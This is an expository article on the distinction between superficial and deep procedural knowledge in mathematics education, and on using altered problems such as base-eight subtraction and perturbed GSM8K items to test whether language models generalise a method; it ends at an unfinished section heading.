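# Superficial and deep procedural knowledge as a test of whether a language model has generalised a mathematical method

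## Superficial and deep knowledge of a procedure

A mathematical procedure is a series of steps for reaching a goal, such as subtracting in columns or solving a linear equation. Two students can carry out the same procedure equally well but know it very differently. Education researchers say that a student has superficial procedural knowledge if they can only reproduce the steps, and deep procedural knowledge if they can also explain what the steps are for, can tell when they apply, and would use a shorter method if the problem allowed it.

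The difference also matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a model correctly solves 4(x + 2) = 12 by expanding the bracket, subtracting 8 and dividing by 4 to get x = 1. It may have a general method for linear equations, or it may have only a template, a stored solution pattern that it applies to problems that look a certain way, filling in their numbers. Both would produce the same working and answer on this equation. Anyone who wants to rely on the model for less familiar problems would like to know which it has, but they can't tell from another correct answer to an equation of the same shape.

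### Language models, benchmarks and contamination

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including mathematics textbooks, academic papers and collections of problems. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models learn mathematical terminology and patterns of reasoning from this material. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. On familiar problems, a template produces correct answers as well as a method does, so this reward can reinforce either one.

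Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. They compare the model's final answer to each problem with the known answer and report the percentage correct. Two widely used benchmarks are GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. A high percentage can be misleading if the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination. The model may then recall the answers without using a method or a template.

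Even when a test is free of contamination, a model can solve a problem by putting new numbers into a pattern it learned in training. The equation 4(x + 2) = 12 may not appear in the training data, but many equations of the same form will. A correct answer to a new problem of that form is therefore little evidence that the model has generalised the method.

People have a related weakness, which psychologists call a mental set. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes the classic example, the water-jug problem, in which participants kept using a complicated method although a simpler one was available. This only partly resembles relying on a template, because someone with a mental set may know the simpler solution but fail to think of it, whereas a solver that has only a template knows no other solution.

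### Concepts and procedures

This vocabulary goes back to Hiebert and Lefevre (1986), the opening chapter of *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*. Star and Stylianides (2013) observe that many researchers still cite that chapter to define either term. Hiebert and Lefevre defined conceptual knowledge as knowledge rich in relationships, "a connected web of knowledge" in which the links matter as much as the separate pieces of information. They divided procedural knowledge into two parts. The first is familiarity with the symbols of mathematics and the conventions for arranging them, which lets a student see that 4(x + 2) = 12 is an equation and that 4)x + = 2( is not. The second consists of rules or procedures for solving problems. They added that many of the procedures students have are probably "chains of prescriptions for manipulating symbols".

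Hiebert and Lefevre drew on three earlier distinctions but did not treat their own as equivalent to any of them. Piaget had separated conceptual understanding from successful action, the psychologist John Anderson had separated declarative from procedural knowledge, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler had separated knowing that from knowing how.

The split between superficial and deep procedural knowledge came almost twenty years after their chapter, from someone else. The 1986 definitions help explain why anyone felt the need for it. They require conceptual knowledge to be well connected but set no standard of quality for procedural knowledge, and the remark about chains of prescriptions suggests that its quality is usually low. Hurrell (2021), in *Conceptual Knowledge OR Procedural Knowledge or Conceptual Knowledge AND Procedural Knowledge*, describes a student who can recite the place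 value of each digit in a number from having memorised the labels. Hurrell does not call this conceptual knowledge, because it links to nothing else. But it is hardly knowledge of how to solve anything either, so it does not clearly fit either of the 1986 definitions.

The list of parallel distinctions that Hurrell reproduces from the chapter contains the same mixture. Anderson's pair, declarative and procedural, refers to two different things a person might know, while Baroody's 1984 pair, mechanical and meaningful, looks more like a worse and a better way of knowing the same thing.

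### What someone knows and how well they know it

In *Reconceptualizing Procedural Knowledge*, the mathematics education researcher Jon Star (2005) set out to separate the type of knowledge from its quality, and called for renewed attention to students' knowledge of procedures, which researchers had neglected. He took the idea of depth from *Types and qualities of knowledge* (de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler, 1996), which had proposed a grid with types of knowledge along one side and qualities along the other. Type is what a person knows, and quality is how they know it, including how deep, general, automatic and well structured the knowledge is. In this tradition, deep knowledge is associated with understanding, flexibility, evaluation and critical judgement, and superficial knowledge with rote learning, reproduction and inflexibility.

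Star's table, which Star and Stylianides reprint, has rows for procedural and conceptual knowledge and columns for superficial and deep knowledge. Star labelled the superficial procedural cell as the common usage of "procedural knowledge" and the deep conceptual cell as the common usage of "conceptual knowledge". The other two cells, for deep procedural and superficial conceptual knowledge, each contain a question mark. Researchers had been talking as if these two kinds of knowledge did not exist.

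Both empty cells are easy to fill. Hurrell's student with the memorised place-value labels has superficial conceptual knowledge. Someone with deep procedural knowledge might look at 4(x + 2) = 12, notice that 4 divides 12, and go straight to x + 2 = 3. Given 4(x + 2) = 13, the same person would expand the bracket, because dividing first would bring in a fraction a line earlier than necessary. Knowing both methods, and why one is preferable for a given equation, is all knowledge about procedures.

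The confusion Star complained of had practical effects. Star and Stylianides describe a test item that asks students to define the equals sign. A psychologist will readily call the item conceptual, because the equals sign is a concept. A mathematics educator is more likely to say that it depends, since a student might have memorised the definition. The psychologist uses "conceptual knowledge" to mean a type of knowledge, while the educator uses it to mean a quality of knowledge, so they can keep disagreeing about what a set of scores means even when they agree about what the students did.

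### Many tests for concepts, one for procedures

The 2005 table grew out of an earlier criticism of how researchers measured knowledge. Star (1999), in *On the Relationship Between Knowing and Doing in Procedural Learning*, observed that researchers tested knowledge of concepts in many ways, often by having students talk, but tested knowledge of procedures only by watching students carry them out. They therefore treated conceptual knowledge as many-sided and procedural knowledge as something a student either has or lacks. They also assumed that students had finished learning a concept once they understood it, but had finished learning a procedure once they could carry it out fluently and automatically.

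A pocket calculator would pass a test that checks only whether a procedure is carried out correctly. Such a test cannot distinguish a student who understands long division from one who merely performs it.

To show that there was more to record, Star cited three existing accounts of what understanding a procedure might be. Davis wrote in 1983 that students planning how to solve an unfamiliar problem need a stock of techniques, each mentally tagged with what it can accomplish. Ohlsson and Rees proposed in 1991 that people execute a procedure with understanding when they check each successive state of the problem against their knowledge of the domain's principles and of the purpose of each step. The third account, VanLehn and Brown's theory of planning nets, is the source of the idea that goals and constraints explain why a procedure has the steps it has, and it develops that idea in detail.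 Star grouped the three under the name "planning knowledge".

The 1999 complaint applies fairly well to the testing of language models, since a benchmark that scores final answers tests execution. *SenseMath* (2026), which tests whether models use numerical shortcuts sensibly, makes the same criticism, that the usual metrics mostly establish whether a model can execute a reasoning procedure. It then contrasts procedural competence with a "deeper, declarative understanding" of numerical structure. This repeats the diagonal of Star's table, because it treats conceptual knowledge as deep and leaves no place for deep knowledge of procedures. Some schemes are finer-grained. *Beyond Scores* (2026) divides mathematical ability into a long list that separates constructing a procedure for a novel problem from executing a procedure accurately. It puts judging whether a solution is valid or efficient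 under a different heading, so the list includes the components of deep procedural knowledge but does not group them together.

What a broader set of questions about one procedure looks like can be seen in Belter (2009), in *The Impact of Teaching Algebra with a Focus on Procedural Understanding*, a study from an undergraduate research journal. It uses eight questions that Hasenbank and colleagues had adapted from a framework of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics:

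- What is the goal of the procedure?
- What sort of answer should I expect?
- How do I carry out the procedure?
- What other procedures could I use?
- Why does the procedure work?
- How can I verify my answer?
- When is this the best procedure to use?
- What else can I use this procedure to do?

An ordinary test of execution covers the question of how to carry the procedure out and leaves the other seven alone.

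Belter also gives some idea of how much better students can be at executing a procedure than at interpreting its result. On a year-end test, 257 students had to find x from 3x + 4y = 14 and y = −(5/2)x. The answer is −2, and 48 students earned full marks. On the next item, students had to say what this answer means for the graphs of the two equations, which is that the graphs cross at (−2, 5). Four students earned full marks on this item, and three earned full marks on both.

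That gap is striking, but the item is open to an objection. A student could know substitution thoroughly, including when it works better than elimination and how to check the result, and still never think of graphs. Failing the item shows that the student hasn't connected an algebraic answer to a graph. That could be a gap in their knowledge of the procedure or in their knowledge of what equations and graphs are. Researchers had debated almost exactly this question two years earlier.

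### The dispute over where depth comes from

Baroody, Feil and Johnson (2007), in *An alternative reconceptualization of procedural and conceptual knowledge*, assessed Star's proposal and offered a rival one. Star replied in the same issue of the journal.

Both sides thought that students need concepts and procedures, and neither defined procedural knowledge as rote. Baroody and colleagues pointed out that procedures often contain other procedures, so procedural knowledge has connections of its own. They also agreed with Star, in effect, that rich connections should not be part of the definition of conceptual knowledge. Hurrell reports that their reason was that a novice's knowledge of concepts is often disjointed and takes time to become connected.

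They parted over depth. Star's argument, put in steps, runs roughly as follows.

- What a person knows and how well the person knows it are separate matters.
- Procedures are among the things a person can know, so a person can know them well or badly.
- To know a procedure well is to use it flexibly and with critical judgement.
- A person can have that flexibility and judgement through knowledge of procedures, without getting them from concepts.

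Baroody and colleagues accepted the separation of type from quality, since their own model keeps both, but they found Star's account of depth too narrow. According to Hurrell's summary, they thought that Star had equated deep knowledge with richly connected knowledge and had left out how organised, abstract and accurate it is, and whether it extends to everyday situations. This objection seems fair, but Star could accept most of it by adding these qualities to the definition of deep knowledge.

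Their other objection is harder to reconcile with Star's table, which puts procedures and concepts in separate rows and shows no links between them. In the model of Baroody and colleagues, each depends on the other, and knowledge of a procedure becomes deep through its links with concepts. Superficial knowledge yields what they called routine expertise, which works on familiar tasks but fails on new ones. Adaptive expertise, which a person can also apply creatively and appropriately to new tasks, requires deep knowledge of both procedures and concepts. If they are right, no one has the deep procedural knowledge in Star's table without also having deep conceptual knowledge.

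In *A Rejoinder Foregrounding Procedural Knowledge*, Star (2007) still maintained that students can come to know procedures deeply, flexibly and with critical judgement. Star described these achievements as "exclusively about students' knowledge of procedures" and argued that they need not result from connections to concepts.

A solver who cancels the x on both sides of x(x + 2) = 3x gets x + 2 = 3, reports x = 1, and misses the other solution, x = 0. A more careful solver knows that cancelling is safe only if the cancelled quantity cannot be zero. On Star's view, this is knowledge of the limits of a procedure. Baroody and colleagues could respond that understanding this limit requires concepts, namely what division is and what it means for two equations to have the same solutions. But many people learn never to cancel the unknown after losing marks for it, and they follow the rule reliably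 without being able to justify it. Star has to count that kind of knowledge as deep, at least when there is enough of it, while Baroody and colleagues have to count it as one more memorised rule.

Prevailing usage leans towards Baroody and colleagues. Crooks and Alibali (2014), in *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics*, collected definitions of conceptual knowledge from 85 sources, some of which fell into several categories. Connections within a domain figured in 65% of the sources, general principles in 56%, and knowing why procedures work in 28%. In more than a quarter of the sources, conceptual knowledge therefore includes something Star would call deep knowledge of a procedure. Crooks and Alibali's own proposal also includes it, dividing conceptual knowledge into general principles and the principles underlying procedures. Among the reported benefits of conceptual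 knowledge, they list judging which procedure suits a situation and extending a procedure to novel problems. Star counts both abilities as part of deep procedural knowledge itself.

None of this shows that Star was wrong, because counting definitions only shows how researchers usually define the term. Some evidence does help Star's case. *Strategy flexibility in university mathematics* (2023), which used one of the measures of flexibility that researchers have since developed, found highly accurate students at every level of flexibility, so flexibility is not just more of the skill that produces right answers. The finding doesn't show whether the flexible students became flexible by learning concepts. Star's case looks strongest for choosing among strategies, which a person might well learn from long experience of using them. It looks weakest for knowing why a step is legitimate, which is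 hard to explain without mentioning a principle.

### What a test would be measuring

Eight years after the exchange, Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, defined the two kinds of knowledge purely by type, with conceptual knowledge as knowledge of concepts and procedural knowledge as knowledge of procedures. They report some consensus that it was a mistake to define either by its quality, as Hiebert and Lefevre had done by defining conceptual knowledge as richly connected.

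There is also evidence that each kind of knowledge improves the other. In one study of middle-school students learning to solve equations, conceptual knowledge predicted later gains in procedural knowledge, and procedural knowledge predicted gains in conceptual knowledge just as strongly. In an experiment, children who had a brief lesson on a procedure for problems such as 6 + 3 + 4 = 6 + __ then understood equality better than children who had no lesson, and children who had a lesson on the concept became better at the procedure. Children who practised arithmetic problems in an order that followed conceptual principles gained both kinds of knowledge, while those who practised the same problems in random order made only modest gains in procedural knowledge and none in conceptual knowledge.

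These results show that one kind of knowledge helps produce the other, but they don't establish the claim by Baroody and colleagues that the two depend on each other. A person could still end up with a great deal of one and little of the other, and Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that individuals differ in which is stronger. Studies of this sort also almost always measure procedural knowledge by the accuracy of answers or procedures, so they provide much less evidence about how concepts relate to knowing procedures deeply than about how they relate to getting procedures right.

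The choice among these views changes what a language model's test scores mean, even when the problems stay the same. Suppose a test contains altered versions of a familiar problem, a request for several solution strategies, and questions about what each step is for. On Star's view, all of this can measure the depth of the model's procedural knowledge, and a model could do well while having a poor grasp of the surrounding concepts. On the view of Baroody and colleagues, the test measures procedural and conceptual knowledge together. A model that fails might lack either one, so the tester would want separate questions about concepts to find out which. Crooks and Alibali would class the questions about why steps work as a test of conceptual knowledge. Star and Stylianides use a problem about fractions to show at length that one task can support several such readings.

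Rittle-Johnson and colleagues instead distinguish tasks by how familiar they are. A procedural task is of a type the person has solved before, so they already know a procedure for it. Sometimes the task has an unfamiliar feature, and the person must recognise that the procedure still applies or adapt it slightly. A conceptual task must be relatively unfamiliar, so that the person has to work out the answer from principles. They add that continuous measures are better than classifying a person as having or lacking a kind of knowledge, because older yes-or-no claims about which kind children acquire first proved untenable.

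A researcher can estimate how familiar a problem is to schoolchildren because their teacher knows what the class has covered. This is much harder with a language model, because its training data include more textbooks, papers and problem sets than anyone could read, and outsiders usually cannot inspect them. An altered equation that looks new to the person who wrote it may be routine for the model, in which case a correct answer is evidence that the model has learned many templates. If superficial and deep knowledge are distinguished by familiarity, contamination can change which kind of knowledge a problem measures as well as inflate the score.

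## The goals and constraints behind a procedure

A tester has to know what a memorised method depends on to alter a problem so that the method stops working. The steps alone don't show this. For example, someone subtracting 27 from 52 on paper crosses out the 5, writes 4 above it, turns the 2 into 12 and subtracts in each column. These steps don't show which action would have to change in base eight, or which one the solver could drop if a column could hold a negative digit. Davis, Ohlsson and Rees, and VanLehn and Brown each described part of what the steps leave out, and Star brought their work together.

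### Knowing what a step is for

According to Star's summary, the mental tags that Davis described also record which goals and subgoals a technique serves. For 4(x + 2) = 12, "expand the bracket" and "divide both sides by 4" would have much the same tag, since each gets rid of the bracket. A student who knows both tags can see that the techniques are alternatives. A template is triggered by how the problem looks and has no such tag.

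In *Levels of Competence in Procedural Skills*, Star (1999) describes teaching Noah, a 14-year-old who had not yet covered equation solving in class, to match patterns with actions. For example, on seeing a line like x + 7 = 12, Noah learned to subtract 7 from both sides. Over four sessions of about 45 minutes, Star did not mention what any action was for or which should come first. Noah soon performed each action correctly but could not at first use them to solve equations. Even with an algorithm for equations of the form ax + b = c, and fluency in every action that longer equations require, Noah could not necessarily solve equations with several brackets and x on both sides.

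Noah eventually succeeded by using rules of thumb. Noah learned what order the steps could come in, what each step achieved, and which equations each rule suited. One student is limited evidence, but Noah learned this without being taught concepts, which is the kind of example Star needs in the dispute with Baroody and colleagues.

Ohlsson and Rees (1992) were more interested in how a solver notices errors by checking each new state of a problem. In *A Model of Knowledge-Based Skill Acquisition*, they built a computer model that does this checking. The model's knowledge consists of constraints, each with one condition for when it is relevant and another for when it is satisfied. For example, if a vehicle is moving along Fifth Avenue, a one-way street, it should be going east. The constraint is irrelevant to vehicles elsewhere, and a vehicle going west along the avenue violates it.

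After each step, the model checks the new state of the problem against every constraint. If a constraint is relevant but not satisfied, the model treats the result as an error, attributes the error to the last rule it used, and narrows the conditions under which that rule applies. The model uses constraints only to rule out results, not to generate steps.

Given principles such as the one-to-one matching of numbers with objects, the model learned to count and could transfer the skill to other counting tasks. Ohlsson and Rees concluded that generality lies in knowledge of the subject rather than in the skill, so they expected the skill alone to transfer poorly. They made no strong claim that people learn this way. But if they are right about where generality lies, a solver who has only the steps lacks the knowledge needed to adapt them.

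### Knowing why the procedure has those steps

In *Planning Nets*, VanLehn and Brown (1978) wanted to represent the reasoning someone might have used to design a procedure. They used "teleologic semantics" to mean knowledge of what each part of a procedure is for and how the parts fit together. A person with this knowledge knows both the procedure's visible steps and its design.

*Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) illustrates the difference with a recipe for gravy. A novice knows which ingredients to add and in what order. An expert also knows that certain steps make a thickener out of flour, and can therefore use cornstarch when the flour runs out. If the gravy is lumpy, the expert can work out that the flour and fat did not cook long enough. VanLehn called the novice's knowledge schematic and the expert's teleological.

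When describing other people's research, VanLehn used the older labels, explaining "schematic" as procedural and "teleological" as conceptual. Star's idea of depth relies most on VanLehn's account of goals and constraints, but Star counted it as knowledge of procedures.

VanLehn and Brown studied analogies between procedures to find out how to represent a design. Some ways of doing arithmetic seem nearly the same to an expert, and a good representation should make them look that way. Many of VanLehn and Brown's examples use Dienes blocks, a classroom material in which a small cube stands for one, a stick of ten cubes for ten and a flat square of ten sticks for a hundred.

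They began with traces, which are lists of the actions someone performed on one occasion. Adding with Dienes blocks is similar to adding on paper, but the two traces have hardly any matching actions, because writing a 4 corresponds to putting down four blocks and writing an 8 corresponds to putting down eight.

A flow chart is more general because it replaces repeated actions with loops and tests. VanLehn and Brown compared two people subtracting with identical unit blocks. Both remove a block from each of two piles until the bottom pile is empty, but one person uses one hand and the other uses both. Anyone would call this the same method, yet the flow charts share almost no structure because the steps come in a different order.

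Brown and Burton developed procedural nets to model children's errors in arithmetic. The nets divide a procedure into subprocedures, with less emphasis on their order. They worked poorly when VanLehn and Brown used them to compare subtraction with one big heap of Dienes blocks to subtraction with sorted piles. The two nets shared 6 parts, while 10 were only in one and 16 only in the other.

VanLehn and Brown thought the problem was that all three representations describe the finished procedure, in which a trivial decision, such as how many hands to use, can affect many steps. A representation has to include the reasons for the steps to separate trivial decisions from important ones. They relied on intuitions about which procedures are close and said that reliable measurements were still to come, so their work is weak evidence about how experts think. The point about traces doesn't depend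 on that evidence, however, and it applies to a language model's written working, which is a trace. A solution may match the textbook line for line without any reasons behind its steps, and two solutions with different lines may rest on the same reasons.

### Deriving a procedure from its constraints

A planning net records how a procedure is derived from a list of constraints. For subtraction with unit blocks, VanLehn and Brown listed eight constraints. One defines the goal, which is that the top pile is the answer once the bottom pile is empty. Another requires any decrease in the bottom pile to equal the decrease in the top pile, and a third makes all blocks count the same. The other five describe hands and blocks. For example, a hand must be empty before it picks anything up, and it picks up exactly one block.

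The derivation takes twelve steps, and most of them repair a plan that breaks a constraint.

- The goal is to empty the bottom pile, so the plan begins as a loop that picks up a block from that pile until none are left.
- On the second time round, the hand is already full. The plan now needs a step that puts the block down on the table.
- The bottom pile shrinks but the top pile doesn't, which breaks the rule about equal decreases. The plan needs a second hand to take a block from the top pile.
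- The two hands must hold equal amounts. Each holds exactly one block and all blocks count the same, so the plan needs nothing further here.
- The second hand must also be empty before it picks anything up, so it gets a step for putting its block down.
- Nothing determines which hand should go first, and the planner picks an order arbitrarily.

The result is an ordinary flow chart, but now each action has a reason. Taking a block from the top pile is essential because of what subtraction is, while putting blocks down is necessary only because a hand can hold a limited number. Someone with a bigger grip could skip putting them down.

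Each node in the net is a partly finished plan, and each link is an inference that turns one plan into the next. Links are labelled with the constraint or common-sense rule behind the inference. The net branches where two inferences do not depend on each other. To compare two procedures, VanLehn and Brown map one net onto the other and look for the largest part that matches.

Suppose we replace the unit blocks with Dienes blocks. The constraint that all blocks count the same then becomes the constraint that two blocks count the same only if they have the same shape. Almost all of the old net still matches, but one link is replaced by a group of inferences about trading blocks until the shapes agree.

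However, a large mismatch between two nets can come from a single decision, so its size can be misleading. Sorting the blocks into piles adds many steps, but they all follow from the decision to keep the blocks sorted. VanLehn and Brown therefore focus on the points where two nets begin to diverge, which they call difference generators, and give little weight to how much follows from them. They also advise putting as little as possible into each constraint, so that a small variation in a procedure corresponds to replacing one constraint in the list. A tester needs such a list to change exactly one thing about a problem.

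Their best example of a hidden constraint is carrying. In 52 + 49, a solver could invent a digit for eleven and leave it in the units column. They explain that carrying gives every number exactly one written form, a property they call canonicity. Carrying makes addition slightly slower, but it makes numbers easier to compare, because someone can start from the left and stop at the first column that differs. With an unrestricted heap of blocks, that person would have to count everything, since many small blocks can make up for a missing big one. A solver may know that carrying keeps each column to one digit without knowing why that is useful, and a test could check for either kind of knowledge.

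### Borrowing in 52 − 27

A base-ten number in standard form has a single digit from 0 to 9 in each column. To work out 52 − 27, a solver has to take 7 from 2 in the units column, but writing −5 there would break this rule. The solver therefore takes one ten from the 5, leaving 4, and adds it to the 2 to make 12. Then 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 2 = 2, so the answer is 25. Borrowing temporarily takes the top number out of standard form, since its units column holds 12, so that the answer can be in standard form. VanLehn and Brown therefore treat borrowing as the reverse of carrying.

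In base eight, the left column counts eights and the digits run from 0 to 7, so the numerals 52 and 27 now stand for forty-two and twenty-three. To subtract 27 from 52, the solver still has to borrow, and for the same reason, but borrowing brings over eight instead of ten. The units column then holds ten, ten minus seven is 3, and the answer is 23, which stands for nineteen. A solver who still borrows ten calculates 12 − 7 = 5 and writes 25. This is a carry-over error, a wrong answer that comes from applying the familiar method unchanged to a problem where it does not hold.

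The kind of monitoring Ohlsson and Rees describe could catch the mistake. In base eight, 27 plus 25 is 54, not 52, so a solver who checks the answer by adding will see that it is wrong. But a solver who also carries at ten when adding will get 52, and the check will seem to confirm the wrong answer.

If columns in base ten can hold negative digits, 52 − 27 can be solved without borrowing. The tens column gives 5 − 2 = 3 and the units column gives 2 − 7 = −5. Three tens and minus five units are worth 25, which is correct. The drawback, as VanLehn and Brown's account of canonicity would lead one to expect, is that 25 now has two written forms. Comparing numbers from the left also no longer works, because 3 tens and −5 is less than 2 tens and 9 even though it starts with the larger digit.

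### From constraints to test items

VanLehn and Brown proposed explaining constraints to learners by showing them pairs of procedures that differ in one constraint. With small changes, the same idea can be used to write test items.

1. Choose a seed problem, that is, a familiar problem from which to make variants, and write down the steps that solve it.
2. Beside each step, write the constraint that makes the step necessary.
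3. Change one constraint and keep the others, as far as the mathematics allows.
4. Work out how the procedure has to change, and what answer the new procedure gives.
5. Run the original procedure without any adjustment and record its answer.
6. Choose numbers for which the two answers differ.

Changing one constraint sometimes requires changing another. VanLehn and Brown list the use of base ten separately from canonicity, but if a tester makes the left column worth eight and keeps all ten digits, eight can be written as either 8 or 10. To preserve canonicity, the tester also has to remove the digits 8 and 9.

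The choice of numbers also matters. Subtracting 22 from 57 gives 35 in either base and requires no borrowing, so it doesn't test whether the solver can borrow correctly in base eight. For 50 − 21, a solver who borrows ten gets 29 instead of 27, but may notice the mistake because base eight has no digit 9. For 52 − 27, the same mistake gives 25, which is a valid number in base eight.

VanLehn tried something similar with five adults who were competent at arithmetic but were not computer programmers. Each of nine tasks added a constraint to ordinary addition or subtraction, so the person had to redesign part of the procedure. An easy one was to add from left to right. A harder one was to invent another way of borrowing, which for 53 − 26 means adding one to the 2 instead of taking one from the 5. One person could do none of the tasks, and the other four could do some but not all.

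VanLehn called the results equivocal and left open whether the successful adults already knew the purposes of the steps or worked them out on the spot. A test of a language model leaves the same question open, though working the purposes out on the spot may be good enough for someone who only wants the model to cope with unfamiliar problems. The failure of some competent adults is a bigger difficulty for such a test. Five people are too few to set a standard, but a model that fails some altered problems may understand ordinary subtraction as well as many people who use it every day.

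### Three kinds of variant

The recipe produces items that differ in whether the familiar method still works. In a same-method variant it works unchanged, and in a changed-rule variant it works after an adjustment. In a method-breaking variant it fails, although the problem looks like the seed.

| Problem | What the solver can do | Correct answer | Familiar method, unadjusted | Kind of variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
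| 83 − 46 in base ten | Borrow ten | 37 | 37 | Same-method |
| 52 − 27 in base ten, negative digits allowed | Skip borrowing, or borrow as usual | 25, in either form | 25 | Same-method |
| 52 − 27 in base eight | Borrow eight | 23 | 25 | Changed-rule |
| 27 − 52 in base ten | Subtract the other way round and put a minus sign in front | −25 | Gets stuck | Method-breaking |

Allowing negative digits only relaxes a rule, unlike the change to base eight. Any answer that was acceptable before is still acceptable, so the old method still works, although its borrowing step is no longer necessary. A score based on the value of the answer therefore can't distinguish a solver who sees this from one who doesn't. The tester has to read the working, or ask whether borrowing was necessary.

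Same-method variants are the weakest evidence of depth, though they can still expose a bad template. VanLehn argued that children learn subtraction mainly by generalising from examples, and that textbooks introduce borrowing with two-column problems. In these problems the column next to the units is also the leftmost, so some children conclude that they should always borrow from the leftmost column. They get every two-column problem right, but a third column reveals the error. On 365 − 109, they borrow from the 3 instead of the 6 and answer 166 instead of 256.

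Changing the number base has become a common way to test language models. In a changed-rule variant such as 52 − 27 in base eight, an answer of 25 strongly suggests that the solver borrowed ten. The correct answer, 23, is harder to interpret, because the solver may have converted both numbers to base ten, subtracted, and converted the result back. This is sensible and shows that the solver noticed the change of base, but it doesn't show that they know how borrowing depends on the base.

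The last problem in the table, 27 − 52, has the same digits and layout as the seed, but in the tens column the solver has to take 5 from 2 with no further column to borrow from. Someone who borrows anyway writes 75, while someone who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column writes 35. If negative digits are allowed, the problem is routine again, because the columns give −3 and 5, and −30 + 5 = −25. Whether a variant breaks a method therefore depends on the other constraints and on how broadly the tester defines the method. A teacher who counts "put the larger number on top" as part of column subtraction would call 27 − 52 an ordinary exercise. The boundary is usually clearer in competition mathematics, and the benchmark MATH-Perturb includes problems altered so that the original solution method no longer applies.

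### Predicting the wrong answer

The recipe assumes that a tester can predict what a solver with only a template will write. Research on children's subtraction gives this assumption some support. VanLehn's colleagues found that many children make systematic errors, which they called bugs, and that a correct procedure with one or two small changes could often reproduce a child's answers digit for digit. A child with a bug has a faulty procedure for ordinary subtraction, while a carry-over error can come from using a correct procedure in the wrong setting, but both produce wrong answers that a tester can recognise.

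Predicting bugs before seeing them proved much harder. VanLehn's theory of how children learn subtraction generated 49 bugs, of which 25 turned up among 1,147 pupils, 17 were plausible but did not turn up, and 7 were so odd that VanLehn doubted anyone would ever have them. The same pupils had another 51 bugs that the theory did not generate. A carry-over error is easier to predict, because the tester knows the familiar method and only has to run it. Prediction becomes hard again when the method reaches a step that can't be carried out, as it does on 27 − 52.

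VanLehn and Brown had studied what children do at such points. They usually improvise a way to carry on, which the researchers called a repair. For example, a child who has not learned to borrow across a zero gets stuck on 305 − 109, where the correct answer is 196. One repair is to add ten to the 5 without taking it from another digit, which gives 206. Another is to take one from the 3 but leave the zero as it is, which gives 106.

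The same child may use different repairs on different problems. In a chapter on repair theory, VanLehn described a third-grader who correctly solved four problems with simple borrowing and then missed two that required borrowing from zero. On one, the child skipped the step of taking one from the zero, and on the other, the child went back to the units column and took the smaller digit from the larger. VanLehn traced both errors, which look like separate bugs, to the same gap in the child's knowledge.

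A model may therefore be following a template even when its wrong answer differs from the predicted one. The predicted carry-over error is good evidence of a template on changed-rule variants, where the familiar method runs to the end. On method-breaking variants, where that method gets stuck, it makes more sense to list several likely repairs and read the model's working.

### Several nets for one procedure, and none for most

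A further difficulty is that people can perform the same steps for different reasons. According to the derivation above, a solver borrows because each column of the answer must hold a permitted digit. But VanLehn and Brown also describe pupils as subtracting with a memorised table of facts such as 15 − 7 = 8. A pupil might borrow because the table has no entry for 2 − 7. If the tester then allows negative digits, this pupil still has no entry for 2 − 7 and will reasonably keep borrowing. The tester would be wrong to conclude that the pupil doesn't know what borrowing is for. VanLehn and Brown expected people to differ in this way, and restricted their theory to experts partly to avoid the problem.

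Some reasons for a step depend on the circumstances. In VanLehn and Brown's account, people subtract from right to left because the crossings-out then fall in the top number and the answer stays legible, a reason that doesn't apply to someone working in their head. VanLehn and Brown also compare ordinary addition with a version in which the solver adds every column before carrying. The second version requires more writing but less memory, so which is better depends on whether paper or memory is scarcer. A grader who accepts only the textbook's reason for a step may therefore mark a language model's good answer wrong.

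The same operation can also have more than one procedure. Ohlsson, Rees and Ernst (1992), in *The Cognitive Complexity of Learning and Doing Arithmetic*, compared two subtraction methods in a computer model and found that the usual one, regrouping, was harder. The alternative that VanLehn asked adults to invent adds ten units to the top number and one ten to the bottom number, so 52 − 27 becomes 12 − 7 = 5 in the units and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens. This works because adding the same amount to both numbers leaves the difference unchanged. A solver who uses this method never reduces the 5, so a question about why the 5 becomes a 4 would make no sense to them. In base eight, however, they must still choose between adding eight and adding ten, and wrongly adding ten gives the same answer as it does with regrouping, 25. Items that score answers on changed-rule variants therefore depend less on the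 solver's method than questions about individual steps do.

Outside arithmetic, a tester usually has no planning net to start from. VanLehn and Brown had applied their theory only to arithmetic, and described their paper as more a proposal than a report of finished research. They estimated that subtraction alone involves about 17 constraints, and said the analysis takes an incredible amount of work. They thought a computer could check parts of it but doubted that anyone could mechanise the choice of constraints, which relied on intuition. A language model could probably draft a list of constraints today, but someone would still have to check it.

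However, the recipe requires only one step and a correct account of what that step depends on, not a complete net. In the equation −4(x + 2) = 12, dividing both sides by −4 gives x + 2 = −3, so x = −5. The division is valid because doing the same thing to two equal quantities leaves them equal. If the equals sign becomes "less than", that reason no longer justifies the step, because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. The correct answer is then x > −5, but a solver who applies the old method unchanged will write x < −5.

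This item meets every requirement of the recipe but is still a poor test of a language model, because school textbooks drill the rule about reversing the sign. The constraints that are easiest to identify tend to be the ones teachers already warn about. A tester has to find a constraint that the usual exercises don't cover, which is hard to do without a full list.

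## Variants that keep the method or change one of its rules

Same-method variants are the easiest to produce. Once someone has worked out how the numbers in a problem are related, a computer can make thousands of new versions. Changed-rule variants take more thought, because the tester has to know which steps depend on the rule.

### Turning a problem into a generator

In one GSM8K problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. The solver has to find the number of bouncy balls. A tester can generate new problems from this seed problem.

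1. Replace the numbers with variables: x blocks, y animals, z rings and T toys in total.
2. Write the answer as a formula, T − x − y − z.
3. Choose a range for each variable and add any conditions, for instance that the answer must be a positive whole number.
4. Put the original numbers back and check that the formula gives the original answer, 14.
5. Draw new values at random, insert them into the text and calculate the new answer.

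With 40 blocks, 25 animals, 12 rings and 167 toys, the answer is 90. Researchers call the text with its variables, ranges and formula a symbolic template. Since "template" already means a pattern a solver has stored, "generator" is a clearer name for the tester's tool.

If a model solves the original problem but not the new one, it may have memorised the answer 14. It may also be worse at adding larger numbers, or the generator may have produced a faulty problem. A fall in score is good evidence of memorisation only if the tester can rule out the other explanations.

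### Functional MATH

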